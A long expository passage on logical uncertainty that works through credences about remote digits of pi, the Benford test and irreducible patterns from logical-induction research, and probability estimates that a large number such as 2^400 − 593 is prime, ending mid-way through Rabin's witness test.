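# Worked examples of logical uncertainty: how a bounded reasoner can hold intermediate credences about hard-to-compute facts

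## Knowing a program without knowing its output

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person can know the definition of pi and a procedure for computing its decimals, and still have no idea whether the 87,653rd decimal is odd or even. This is awkward for both epistemology and probability theory, because the standard rules of probability describe a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of what they know, which nobody has done. Mathematicians, programmers and card players all hold opinions of intermediate strength about questions that a long enough calculation would settle, and some of these opinions are plainly more sensible than others.

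Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein open their report *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* (2015) with the example of a box. A ball enters through one chute, passes through a very complicated machine, and comes out of one of two other chutes. One reasoner does not know which machine is in the box. Another knows which machine it is and how every part works, but cannot say where the ball will come out because tracing its path takes more computation than the reasoner can perform. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the report, and the abstract in its announcement, *New report*, describes the second reasoner's situation in software terms, as knowing the programming language and the program without knowing what the program outputs.

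*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the box with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the algorithm can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may come from a coin toss they did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which they have not worked out.

Doubt about the coin is *empirical uncertainty* (some authors say environmental uncertainty), which only observation of the world can remove. Doubt about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which the reasoner can remove by calculation alone, given enough paper and time, since they already have everything that fixes the answer. They could also look the digit up, or let the computer run and read the output wire, but the uncertainty still counts as logical because neither observation is necessary.

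Most real problems mix empirical and logical uncertainty. A poker player does not know which cards the opponent holds, which is empirical uncertainty, and may also not have worked out which hands those cards could make, which is logical uncertainty because the answer follows from rules the player knows. The computer example can also involve both, if an unseen coin decides which of two remote digits the program examines. A reasoner who then sees the coin learns which digit matters but is still just as unsure whether that digit is odd or even.

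Someone who is sure of the program, and sure that the hardware runs it faithfully, can be unsure what will appear on the wire only because they are unsure of a fact about pi. Treating the doubt as one about a physical event removes the logical uncertainty only for a reasoner who distrusts the machine.

### What the probability axioms require

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. It can be read as a price, so someone whose credence in a claim is 0.5 will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A *bounded reasoner* is one with limited time, memory and computing power, which includes every person and computer.

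Probability theory usually assigns probabilities to events, but it can also assign them to sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the axioms for sentences. No sentence has a probability below 0. Every logical truth has probability 1. If two sentences are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A reasoner whose credences obey these rules is *coherent*.

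The trouble arises because a coherent reasoner believes B at least as firmly as A whenever A implies B. In that case B can be true in two incompatible ways, with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative.

Now take a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and let "implies" mean "implies, given those axioms". Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Suppose that D is in fact true, and that the reasoner, who has not computed the digit, gives D a credence of 0.1. An argument that Garrabrant and colleagues set out shows that this reasoner is not coherent:

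1. The axioms of arithmetic settle every digit of pi, so D, being true, follows from them, and therefore 1+1=2 implies D.
2. By coherence, P(1+1=2) ≤ P(D).
3. But P(1+1=2) = 1, so P(D) must be 1 as well, and cannot be 0.1.

The implication in the first line holds even though 1+1=2 has nothing to do with the digits of pi, because in logic a provable sentence follows from any premise. The argument uses 1+1=2 only because everyone is already certain of it. If D were false, the same three lines applied to "not D" would give P(D) = 0. A coherent reasoner must therefore assign probability 1 to the correct claim about a particular digit, out of the ten from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", and 0 to the other nine.

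A coherent reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called *logical omniscience*. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses a theorem that he believes is Haim Gaifman's to show how much doubt remains possible. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, has many models, meaning structures in which all the axioms hold. For someone certain of the axioms, the coherent assignments of credence correspond exactly to the probability distributions over those models, with the credence in a sentence equal to the chance that it holds in a model drawn at random. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the one expressing the consistency of Peano arithmetic, holds in some models and fails in others, so a coherent reasoner may give it a credence of 0.6. A provable sentence holds in every model, so its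 credence must be 1. Every claim about a particular digit of pi is either provable or refutable, so a coherent reasoner must give it a credence of 1 or 0.

A coherent reasoner also cannot learn anything by thinking. Conditioning, the standard rule for revising credences, sets the credence in A after learning E to P(A and E) divided by P(E). When E is a theorem, P(E) is 1 and P(A and E) equals P(A), so the credence in A does not change. Yet, as Yuan remarks, people do change their beliefs about mathematics just by thinking a little longer and proving something they had not known.

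There is a serious argument against discarding coherence. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the probability axioms by pointing out that a reasoner with incoherent prices is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable at those prices but together lose money whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues report Ellery Eells's 1990 reply that this standard is implausibly strong, since a bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the reasoner does not. If D is true, anyone who has computed the digit can buy the bet on D for 10 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar. The seller loses 90 cents because they did not know a digit of pi, which hardly seems irrational. The Dutch book argument, in its original form, therefore does not establish that a bounded reasoner should have had a different price.

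Trying to come closer to coherence can leave a bounded reasoner worse off. The obvious way to do it is to put credence 1 on one of the ten digits and 0 on the rest, but a reasoner who can't tell which digit is correct will usually end up certain of something false. They would pay almost a full dollar for a bet that the earlier reasoner more sensibly priced at 10 cents.

### Good, Savage and Hacking

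The difficulty is older than its present name. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) took probability to be the logic of degrees of belief, not their psychology, so the question is what credence D deserves. Garrabrant and colleagues credit him with recognizing that coherent credences presuppose logical omniscience. They also trace to him the ideas that a limited reasoner should satisfy some weaker version of coherence and that the method of assigning credences should itself be computable.

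The example of the digit comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, which treats probabilities as an individual's degrees of belief. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he imagined a "person required to risk money on a remote digit of π". To comply fully with the theory, this person must compute the digit before betting, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

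Ian Hacking answered the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, pointing out that the problem is entirely general and not specific to pi. Garrabrant and colleagues place him among those who relax the rule about implications so that it applies only to implications the reasoner has proved. The reasoner may then hold a credence of 0.1 in D as long as the digit remains unknown. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the relaxed rule does not determine which credence D should have in the meantime, since it permits 0.1, 0.5 and 0.97 equally.

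Soares and Fallenstein explain the gap differently, using a program that searches all proofs shorter than 10^100 symbols for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and then prints either "proof found" or "no proof found". Both outcomes are imaginable, but one is logically impossible, and nobody knows which. Ordinary probability spreads belief over the ways things might be, but a reasoner who divides belief between these two outcomes gives some of it to an impossibility. A theory of such reasoning therefore has to define these impossible possibilities and specify how much belief each should get initially.

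### How hard a digit is depends on who computes it

Whether a fact is hard to compute depends on what the reasoner has to compute it with. Many people remember from school that the sixth decimal of pi is 2. Anyone who does not can find it with the formula π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), which Samora (2026), in *The Afterlife of Pi*, describes as the gold standard of the mid-nineteenth century. Each arctangent is an infinite sum, arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …, which can be cut off once the remaining terms are too small to matter. Five terms of the first sum and two of the second give 3.1415927, which is enough to fix the sixth decimal and takes only a modest amount of long division.

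The method for computing the 87,653rd decimal is the same, but it takes over 60,000 terms of the first sum, each to more than 87,000 places. William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, spent nearly two and a half years computing pi by hand in his free time and published 607 decimals in 1853. At his average pace, he would have needed some 360 years to reach the 87,653rd, and he would have slowed down, because each further digit needs more terms and greater precision. A present-day laptop with ordinary mathematical software finds the digit in about a second. Most people now are unsure of this digit only because they have not run the program. This is still logical uncertainty, and if they have to price a bet on the digit before the program finishes, they need a credence.

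Computing digits much further out takes an organised effort. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) gives the record as 314 trillion digits, which the technology publication StorageReview and the memory manufacturer Micron computed on a single server in nearly 110 days. The run used 2.1 petabytes of storage, and according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*, storage space and efficiency now matter as well as processor speed. The previous record, set in April 2025, was 300 trillion digits. Nobody had computed the 310 trillionth digit before the new record, and computing it changed neither its value nor anyone's definition of pi.

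Yuan opens with the 10^100th digit and writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has the resources to compute it in a reasonable time. It lies about 3 × 10^85 times further out than the last digit of the record computation. The observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms, so no method that writes down all the digits on the way could succeed, however long it ran. A shortcut to a distant digit is conceivable, so hardness depends on the methods people have found as well as on their machines, but no known method can feasibly compute this digit.

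Two people can therefore be equally reasonable, agree on every definition and axiom, and hold very different credences in the same mathematical claim. For example, someone with access to StorageReview's disks should be almost sure of the 310 trillionth digit, but someone with only a pencil should not be. The rules of coherence don't account for this difference because they cover only which claims follow from which, not how much time or memory a reasoner has.

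### From an example to a test

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that a major obstacle in this field is that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. They say researchers usually list the features that a good reasoner should intuitively have, then study how these features fit together. They collect seventeen such features from the literature. Worked examples do the same thing more concretely. We take a single claim that a bounded reasoner cannot settle in time, ask what credence seems reasonable and on what grounds, and then check whether a formal theory both permits and explains that credence.

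These are different tests. Coherence fails the first because it rules out a credence of 0.1 for D. Relaxing coherence in Hacking's manner, with nothing added, permits 0.1, but it also permits near-certainty that the 10^100th digit is a 9. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would be suspicious of the methods of anyone who believed that for no reason. A theory explains the credence of 0.1 only if it derives 0.1, or something close to it, from a general rule that also covers other claims and doesn't have the answer built in.

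The judgments about examples are also open to revision. A credence that looks obviously right may rest on a habit of thought that fails elsewhere, and a rule that looks harmless may forbid something sensible, as the rule about implications does. Some of the conflicts can be proved. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no method can have all seventeen features on their list, because some of them are incompatible.

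## Credence in a remote digit of pi and other unseen outputs

The obvious credence that the 10^100th decimal of pi is a 7 is one in ten, but people can reach it in different ways. They may reason that there are ten possible digits and that nothing they know favours any of them. They may look at the trillions of digits already computed, about a tenth of which are 7s. Or they may rely on an unproved conjecture about the whole infinite expansion. These approaches rest on different assumptions and give different answers in other cases, which is easy to overlook because they agree here.

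### Ten answers and no reason to prefer one

According to the *principle of insufficient reason*, someone who knows nothing that favours one possibility over another should give them all the same credence. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, considers a person who has not computed the 10^100th decimal of pi but learns only that it is odd. This person naturally spreads their credence evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so their credence in a 7 rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and their credence in a 4 falls to 0.

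The principle can only divide credence among possibilities the reasoner has listed, and different lists give different answers. If the list is "7" and "not 7", then 7 gets 1/2. Another reasoner might treat the ten sentences from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" as unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways of answering all ten, and if the reasoner considers these equally likely, each sentence gets a credence of 1/2. If they then prove that at least one sentence is true, they rule out the one case where all ten are false. "The digit is 7" is true in 512 of the remaining 1,023 cases, so its credence stays close to 1/2. If they also prove that no two of the sentences can both be true, only ten cases remain and the credence falls to 1/10. The symmetry argument therefore gives 0.1 only after some deduction.

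The same reasoning applies to the last digit of a very large prime. Suppose someone has to bet on the last digit of the trillionth prime before they can find it. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, because numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 are divisible by 2 and numbers ending in 5 are divisible by 5. If they can work out nothing more about the digit, they should give each of these endings a credence of 1/4.

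Someone who gives equal credence to 1, 3, 7 and 9 as the last digit of the trillionth prime has more than symmetry to go on, because mathematicians have proved that the shares of primes with these endings approach equality as one counts more primes. The shares are already close for primes below 100. Leaving out 2, 3 and 5, five end in 1, six in 3, six in 7 and five in 9. The trillionth prime is 29,996,224,275,833, so its last digit is 3.

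### Indifference between the truth and an impossibility

A reasoner with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four endings places three quarters of its belief on impossibilities. Soares and Fallenstein raised the same difficulty about the search for a proof. It may seem senseless to be as confident in each of three impossibilities as in a necessary truth.

*Logical Uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, contains an argument that intermediate credences about hard-to-compute facts lead to absurdity. A person is offered a bet on whether the 10^100th digit of pi is odd, and has a credence of 0.5 that it is. One of the two answers, odd or even, is false, and in logic anything follows from a falsehood, including that the person will win a billion dollars. Since the person gives the false answer a credence of 0.5, they should apparently value the bet at $500 million or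 more.

The mistake is to treat two descriptions of the same parity as interchangeable. The bettor gives zero credence to the claim that the digit has "whichever parity is false", but 0.5 to the claim that it is odd. Since they don't know whether odd is the false parity, they can't infer that an odd digit would make them rich. To infer that, they would have to compute the digit, and then their credence would no longer be 0.5. The argument does succeed against anyone who claims both to be logically omniscient and to be unsure of the digit.

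One can also defend indifference by its results. MacFie assesses credences with *scoring rules*, which assign a penalty based on the credence and whether the claim is true. One of them, the Brier score, counts truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and its penalty is the square of the difference between the credence and the correct value. With a credence of 1/4 in each of the four endings, the penalties add up to (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75, whichever ending is correct. A reasoner who puts all their credence on one ending gets a total penalty of 0 if they are right and 2 if they are wrong. If they can't tell which ending is more likely, they will be wrong about three times in four, for an average penalty of about 1.5.

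This comparison needs many primes. For a single prime, whoever happens to pick the right digit gets the lowest penalty. MacFie concludes that we cannot meaningfully assess credences on one question alone, since the best output is the truth. Looking at the worst case doesn't help either, because a credence of 1/2 has the smallest worst-case penalty for any claim the reasoner can't settle, even "the digit is a 7".

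We can recommend a credence of 0.1 only by looking at average performance over a collection of questions. If a tenth of the digits in the collection are 7s, then a fixed credence x in "this digit is a 7" has an average penalty of 0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9x², which is smallest at x = 0.1. The recommendation therefore depends on the proportion of digits that are 7s.

### The digits already computed

Science News reports that the digit 7 occurs 79,999,775,965 times in the first 800 billion decimal places of pi, which is 224,035 short of an exact tenth. If a fair ten-sided die were rolled 800 billion times, the count for any one face would typically miss a tenth by about as much, since its standard deviation is about 268,000.

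A sequence can contain each digit in the right proportion and still be predictable. If the digits 0123456789 repeat forever, exactly a tenth of them are 7s, but every 6 is followed by a 7. In *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, Trueb (2016) therefore counted all strings of one, two and three digits in about 22.5 trillion decimals. No string's frequency was more than four standard deviations from its expected value. *Digits of pi* (2025) describes large-scale searches of the first trillion digits, published by Plouffe in 2022, that found no patterns.

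The largest test so far uses all 314 trillion digits of the record computation. In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) treated the digits as random numbers. They split the digits into blocks, read each block as the coordinates of a point in a square, and counted how many of about 22.4 trillion points fell inside a quarter circle. If the points are evenly scattered, the proportion inside should be close to π/4. Their count gave an estimate of 3.14159313 for pi, about 1.4 standard errors from the true value, an error that chance could easily produce.

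The known digits of pi give good reason to expect about a tenth of the next trillion to be 7s, but they are weaker evidence about the 10^100th digit. They are the first 314 trillion digits, not a random sample of the whole expansion, and an expansion could have the right proportion of 7s that far and none afterwards. MacFie quotes a related complaint by the logician Gottlob Frege, who thought mathematics poor ground for induction because it lacks the uniformity that makes induction reliable in other fields. As MacFie explains it, mathematical claims may be alike in some ways, but we can tell each one apart from the others, so we can't regard their truth values as repeated draws from one source.

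### Normality

The conjecture that pi is normal would fill this gap. A number is *normal* in base 10 if every string of k digits occurs in its decimals with a limiting frequency of 10^−k, so each digit has frequency 1/10 and each pair of digits 1/100. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost all real numbers are normal, meaning that a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is normal with probability 1. But pi was not picked at random, so Borel's theorem does not show that pi is normal, and nobody has proved that it is. *Every Fifth Real Number is Evil* (2025) describes the normality of pi, e and √2 as something that everyone believes and no one has any idea how to prove.

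That paper also illustrates how mathematicians use the belief. A number is "evil" if the running total of its decimals equals exactly 666 at some point. For random digits, the chance of this is about 1/5. Of the multiples of pi by the first 100,000 primes, 20.105% are evil. Normality doesn't strictly predict this result, because it concerns only the long run, and the running total reaches or passes 666 after about 148 digits. The prediction depends on a looser and stronger assumption, that the digits behave like random ones from the start.

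Normality doesn't determine what credence to have about a single digit either. Suppose the digits of pi at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are replaced with 7s. These changes are too sparse to affect any limiting frequency, since at most 100 of the first 10^100 digits change. So if pi is normal, the new number is too, but its 10^100th digit is certainly a 7.

Some normal numbers have digits that are all easy to find. Two examples are Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, which lists the positive integers, and the Copeland–Erdős number, 0.235711131719…, which lists the primes. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) uses them to show that the right statistics don't make a sequence random. Anyone can find the 10^100th digit of Champernowne's number with pencil and paper. The integers of up to 98 digits fill almost 98% of the places before it, so it lies inside a 99-digit integer, and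 some long division shows that it is a 4. A credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 would be a mistake, even though a tenth of the number's digits are 7s.

The credence of 0.1 for pi therefore depends not only on normality but also on nobody having a quick way to predict the digit any better. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues propose that a good reasoner with no knowledge bearing on a particular claim should match credence to the rate at which similar claims are true. They apply this to pi on the assumption that there is no efficient way to guess its digits.

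### A first digit that defeats symmetry

Sometimes counting the possible answers gives the wrong number. The standard example uses arrow notation, a way of writing very large numbers:

- One arrow means a power, so 3↑k = 3^k.
- Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3↑↑2 = 3^3 = 27 and 3↑↑3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑2 = 3↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of more than 7.6 trillion threes.

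In general, 3↑ⁿk stands for the same expression with n arrows, where 3↑ⁿ1 = 3 and, for n and k above 1, 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)).

What credence should we give to the claim that 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1? Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit. A first digit can't be 0, so treating the other nine as equally likely gives a credence of 1/9, or about 0.111. But 3↑↑↑3 is a power of 3, and powers of 3 begin with a 1 much more often than that. Six of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with a 1.

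The long-run proportion follows from a short argument with logarithms:

1. The number 3^m begins with a 1 exactly when 10^j ≤ 3^m < 2 × 10^j for some whole number j.
2. Taking logarithms to base 10 turns this into j ≤ m × log10(3) < j + log10(2). In other words, the part of m × log10(3) after the decimal point must be less than log10(2), which is about 0.301.
3. The number log10(3), about 0.4771, is irrational. If it were a fraction a/b, then 3^b would equal 10^a, but 3^b is odd and 10^a is even.
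4. The multiples of an irrational number have fractional parts that spread evenly between 0 and 1. Imagine walking around a circular track of length 1 in steps of 0.4771…. You never land on the same point twice, and in the long run equal stretches of track receive equal shares of your steps.
5. The proportion of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 therefore approaches the length of the stretch from 0 to log10(2), which is 0.30103.

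The same argument gives log10(1 + 1/d) for a first digit d, which falls to about 0.046 for 9. These proportions, known as *Benford's law*, also fit many naturally occurring collections of numbers.

Applying Benford's law to the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 is still a guess. The theorem gives the limiting proportion of powers of 3 that start with each digit. It doesn't apply to any particular power, and nobody chose the exponent of 3↑↑↑3 at random.

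The last digit of 3↑ⁿ3 shows how such a guess can fail. Successive powers of 3 end in 3, 9, 7 and 1 in rotation, so a quarter of them end in 7. But every number of the form 3↑ⁿ3 ends in 7, because its exponent is an odd power of 3. Odd powers of 3 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the last digit is the third in the rotation. A reasoner who relied on the frequency among all powers of 3 would assign a credence of 1/4 to the last digit being 7, even though a few lines of arithmetic prove that it is.

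For all anyone knows, the exponent could also favour some first digit. But no comparable shortcut is known for first digits, and computing one directly would require log10(3) to more decimal places than anyone could write down. Garrabrant and colleagues call log10(2) the only reasonable answer for someone who has to reply quickly, though they acknowledge in a footnote that they only presume that the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 follow Benford's law.

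### The Benford test and irreducible patterns

The *Benford test* uses this example to evaluate any program that assigns credences to mathematical sentences under a time limit. The limit is long, but too short to compute 3↑ⁿ3 when n is large. A program passes if its credence in "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches log10(2) as n grows.

A programmer could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version, in which the program must find the right credence for every *irreducible pattern*. An irreducible pattern is roughly a set of claims from which no quick rule can pick out a subset where a different fraction of the claims is true.

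For the exact definition, take an infinite set of sentences, each of which the standard axioms of set theory either prove or refute, and suppose that a program can quickly recognise the members of the set. Let W be any other quick program that selects some of these sentences, let K be its length in bits, and let r be the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that it selects. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up to the number of sentences W selects,

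|r − p| < c × K × √(log log m) / √m.

The permitted gap between r and p shrinks as m grows, about as fast as it would for a tossed coin. The permitted gap is larger for longer rules because there are so many of them that some will seem to work by luck.

The earlier preprint *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proves that the definition is not too strict. If independent tosses of a coin with probability p decided which sentences were provable, the set would almost surely be an irreducible pattern. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with their length, but for a large enough c, the chance that a rule breaks the bound shrinks even faster. The total chance of a violation can therefore be made as small as one likes.

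The altered version of pi, with 7s at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, is normal if pi is, but its digits don't form an irreducible pattern because a very short program can select those positions, where every digit is a 7. With pi itself, a program with enough time to compute the digits could select exactly the places where a 7 occurs, so the digits considered must be too far out to compute within the time limit, even as that limit grows.

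*Logical Induction* uses the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, Ack(3, 3) is only 61, but Ack(4, 4) has more digits than anyone could write out. The claims "the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7" plausibly form an irreducible pattern with probability 0.1. A logical inductor provably learns frequencies of a similar kind, but nobody has proved that these digits have the required property.

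### Which similar claims count?

If credence should match the rate at which similar claims are true, a reasoner has to choose which claims count as similar. The chosen set is called the *reference class*, and every claim belongs to many possible ones. For example, the 10^100th decimal of pi can be grouped with all of pi's decimals or only with those whose position is a power of ten. The 10th, 100th and 1,000th decimals are 5, 9 and 9. None of them is a 7, but nobody would lower their credence in a 7 to 0 because of three cases.

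It is harder to choose a reference class for the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. Among all whole numbers with a given number of digits, a ninth begin with a 1. Among powers of 3, the proportion is about 0.301. The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are the most similar to 3↑↑↑3, but people know the first digits of only two of them, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and neither begins with a 1. A narrow class may provide hardly any evidence, while a wide one may ignore something relevant, as the class of all powers of 3 does when the question is about the last digit. According to MacFie, one reason two people's credences in a mathematical claim may differ is that they embed the question in different larger problems.

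The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct makes this choice by a fixed procedure. To assign a credence to a sentence, it goes through the candidate credences P. For each one, it considers short, quick programs X that recognise some class containing the sentence, and similar programs Y that recognise another class containing it. Among earlier sentences that belong to both classes, it takes those it has had time to settle, Q in number, and finds the fraction F that are true. The penalty for this combination is the larger of two quantities, the length of X and

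|F − P| × √Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q)).

The second quantity is large when the observed frequency differs from P by more than chance would explain, with an allowance for complicated choices of Y. For each P and Y, the algorithm picks the X with the lowest penalty. It then scores each P by the highest of these penalties across all Y, and outputs the P with the lowest score. A simple class can therefore set the credence unless a quickly recognisable part of it that contains the sentence has a clearly different frequency. In the last-digit example, given enough settled cases, the algorithm would find that the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 always end in 7 and reject a credence of 1/4.

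Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this algorithm passes the general version of their test. It would take far too long to run in practice, and they don't try to make its credences satisfy the probability axioms, even in the limit. Their theorem guarantees only that the credences approach the right value as the sequence of sentences continues, which is compatible with any credence in the single claim about 3↑↑↑3. Whether the algorithm approaches 0.301 on the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 depends on the unproved conjecture that they form an irreducible pattern. The algorithm does provide a reason to prefer one reference class to another. If no quick rule can split a class into parts with different frequencies, a bounded reasoner has nothing to gain by looking for a narrower one.

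### Whose uncertainty is it?

One could object that the digits of pi are not random, so the probability that a given digit is 7 can only be 0 or 1. Razeto and Rossi insist that the digits can't be statistically independent, however well they pass the tests, because the definition of pi fixes every digit.

A credence of 0.1 describes the reasoner, not how pi produces its digits, so the objection is not decisive. The 2015 preprint explains that its probabilities refer to the uncertainty someone might have about sentences whose truth they have not calculated, not to random variables. MacFie agrees with Frege that there is nothing random about whether a proof exists, but replies that a bounded reasoner's uncertainty may still be analogous to other kinds of uncertainty.

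LessWrong compares the digit with a coin that has already come up heads. Given the air currents and the tosser's muscle movements, the coin was never going to land tails, yet people say the probability of tails was 0.5. The comparison isn't perfect, because it is easy to imagine the coin landing tails but hard to imagine different mathematics. Still, a bettor who can't tell which answer is correct can set a price without imagining different mathematics.

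The objection does apply to models that treat an unfinished computation as a chance event. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call it a fallacy to treat the outputs of deterministic computations as random, and they credit logical inductors with avoiding it. They quote Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who admitted in a 1991 book that their own theory of limited reasoning treated computations "as if they were stochastic experiments" even when the outcomes were fully determined. Russell and Wefald said their results had only a heuristic basis because they lacked a satisfactory set of axioms for limited reasoners. Critch and Krueger complain that many later models still have the reasoner represent unfinished computations with ordinary probabilities.

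The difference between an unknown digit and a random one affects what a reasoner should pay for a bet. Suppose two computers run the same correct program for the same remote digit of pi, and a bet pays a dollar if both print a 7. If each run independently had a 0.1 probability of printing a 7, the bet would be worth one cent. Since both computers must print the same digit, the bet is worth ten cents to a reasoner whose credence in a 7 is 0.1.

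A reasoner may also fail to notice that two computations give the same result, such as two programs that compute pi from different formulas. Critch and Krueger point out that proving two statements equivalent can take a great deal of computation. Until the reasoner finds out that both programs compute pi, one cent may be a sensible price for a bet that pays a dollar if both print a 7 at the same remote position. Once the reasoner finds out, the price should rise to ten cents, although the reasoner has learned nothing about which digit is there.

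## Credence that a large number is prime

A reasoner who can't compute a remote digit of pi usually has to leave their credence in each possible value at one in ten, but they have more evidence available when judging whether a large number is prime. They can see at once whether the number is odd and check in a few minutes whether 3 divides it, and each result should change their credence.

The logician Haim Gaifman uses 2^400 − 593 as an example in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). This number, which we will call N, has 121 digits. A whole number above 1 is *prime* if its only divisors are 1 and itself, and *composite* otherwise. The schoolbook way to check whether N is prime is to try dividing it by every prime up to its square root, which is about 1.6 × 10^60, but there are too many of these primes for any computer to try them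 all.

### From 1 in 277 to 1 in 63

According to the prime number theorem, about one in every ln x numbers near a large number x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N, ln x is 400 × ln 2, or about 277. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives the same expression for the average gap between primes near a power of 2. The approximation is already good at this size. Bounds in lecture notes by Valiant (2019) put the share of primes among numbers up to 2^400 between 1/279.3 and 1/273.3.

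Someone who knows only roughly how large N is should therefore have a credence of about 1/277 that it is prime. As with the digits of pi, this fraction describes a large collection of numbers, not N itself. Primes are not evenly spaced. A stretch of 592 numbers of this size contains about two primes on average, but the 592 numbers between N and 2^400 contain none.

N is odd, because 2^400 is even and 593 is odd. Every prime of this size is odd, so primes are twice as dense among odd numbers as among all numbers. The credence that N is prime therefore rises to about 1/139.

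Small divisors take slightly more work. When divided by 3, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2 and 1 in turn, so 2^400 leaves 1. Since 593 leaves 2, N leaves 1 − 2 = −1, which is the same as a remainder of 2. Similar sums give remainders of 3 on division by 5 and 4 on division by 7, so none of these primes divides N. A third of all odd numbers are multiples of 3, and at this size none of those is prime. Removing them leaves the same primes among two thirds as many candidates, which multiplies the density by 3/2. In the same way, removing the multiples of 5 multiplies it by 5/4, and removing the multiples of 7 multiplies it by 7/6. Altogether,

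1/277 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6 ≈ 1/63.

This is ordinary conditioning. If N is prime, then 3 does not divide it, so learning that 3 does not divide N means dividing the old credence that N is prime by the credence that 3 does not divide it. That credence was 2/3, so the credence that N is prime rises by a factor of 3/2. A coherent reasoner would have learned nothing from the division, because they would have given "3 does not divide N" a credence of 1 from the start, but the bounded reasoner had not yet done the calculation.

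In *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (1980), the computer scientist Michael Rabin describes a much faster test, but he too suggests starting with small divisors, trying every prime below 1,000 or so. For a number that survives, the factors for these primes multiply to a little over 12, and the credence that it is prime rises to between 1/22 and 1/23.

Multiplying these factors eventually gives the wrong credence. By a theorem of Franz Mertens, the factors for all primes up to x multiply to about 1.78 × ln x. For x = 2^200, the square root of 2^400, the product is about 247, so a number not divisible by any of these primes would get a credence of 247/277, or 0.89, even though it is certainly prime. The error comes from treating divisibility by different primes as independent. This works for 3 and 5, since one number in 15 is a multiple of both, but it fails for very large primes.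 For example, a number below 2^400 can't have three different prime divisors above 2^134, although independence would allow it.

The prime number theorem doesn't give a prior for every kind of number. If someone knows that a number has the form x² + 1, the natural reference class is numbers of that form, and nobody has proved how common primes are among them. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured a density, and Michael Rabin and Vaughan Pratt found very good agreement with it when they tested numbers of several sizes up to about 2^200. A credence based on that density therefore depends on an unproved conjecture supported by some sampling.

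### Witnesses against a composite number

Rabin's test looks for evidence that a number n is composite without trying to find its divisors directly. It relies on Fermat's little theorem, which states that if n is prime and b is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, then b^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Rabin calls b a *witness* to the compositeness of n if at least one of two things happens:

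- b^(n−1) leaves a remainder other than 1, which is impossible for a prime.
- On halving the exponent n − 1 one or more times, as long as the result is a whole number, one finds an exponent e for which b^e − 1 and n share a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than n. That divisor shows that n is composite.

Take n = 341 and b = 2. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2^10 by 341 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2^340. Fermat's theorem therefore doesn't show that 341 is composite. Halving 340 gives 170 and then 85. The remainder for 2^170 is also 1, which doesn't show it either, but the remainder for 2^85 is 2^5 = 32. The difference 32 − 1 = 31 divides 341, so 2 is a witness and 341 = 11 × 31.

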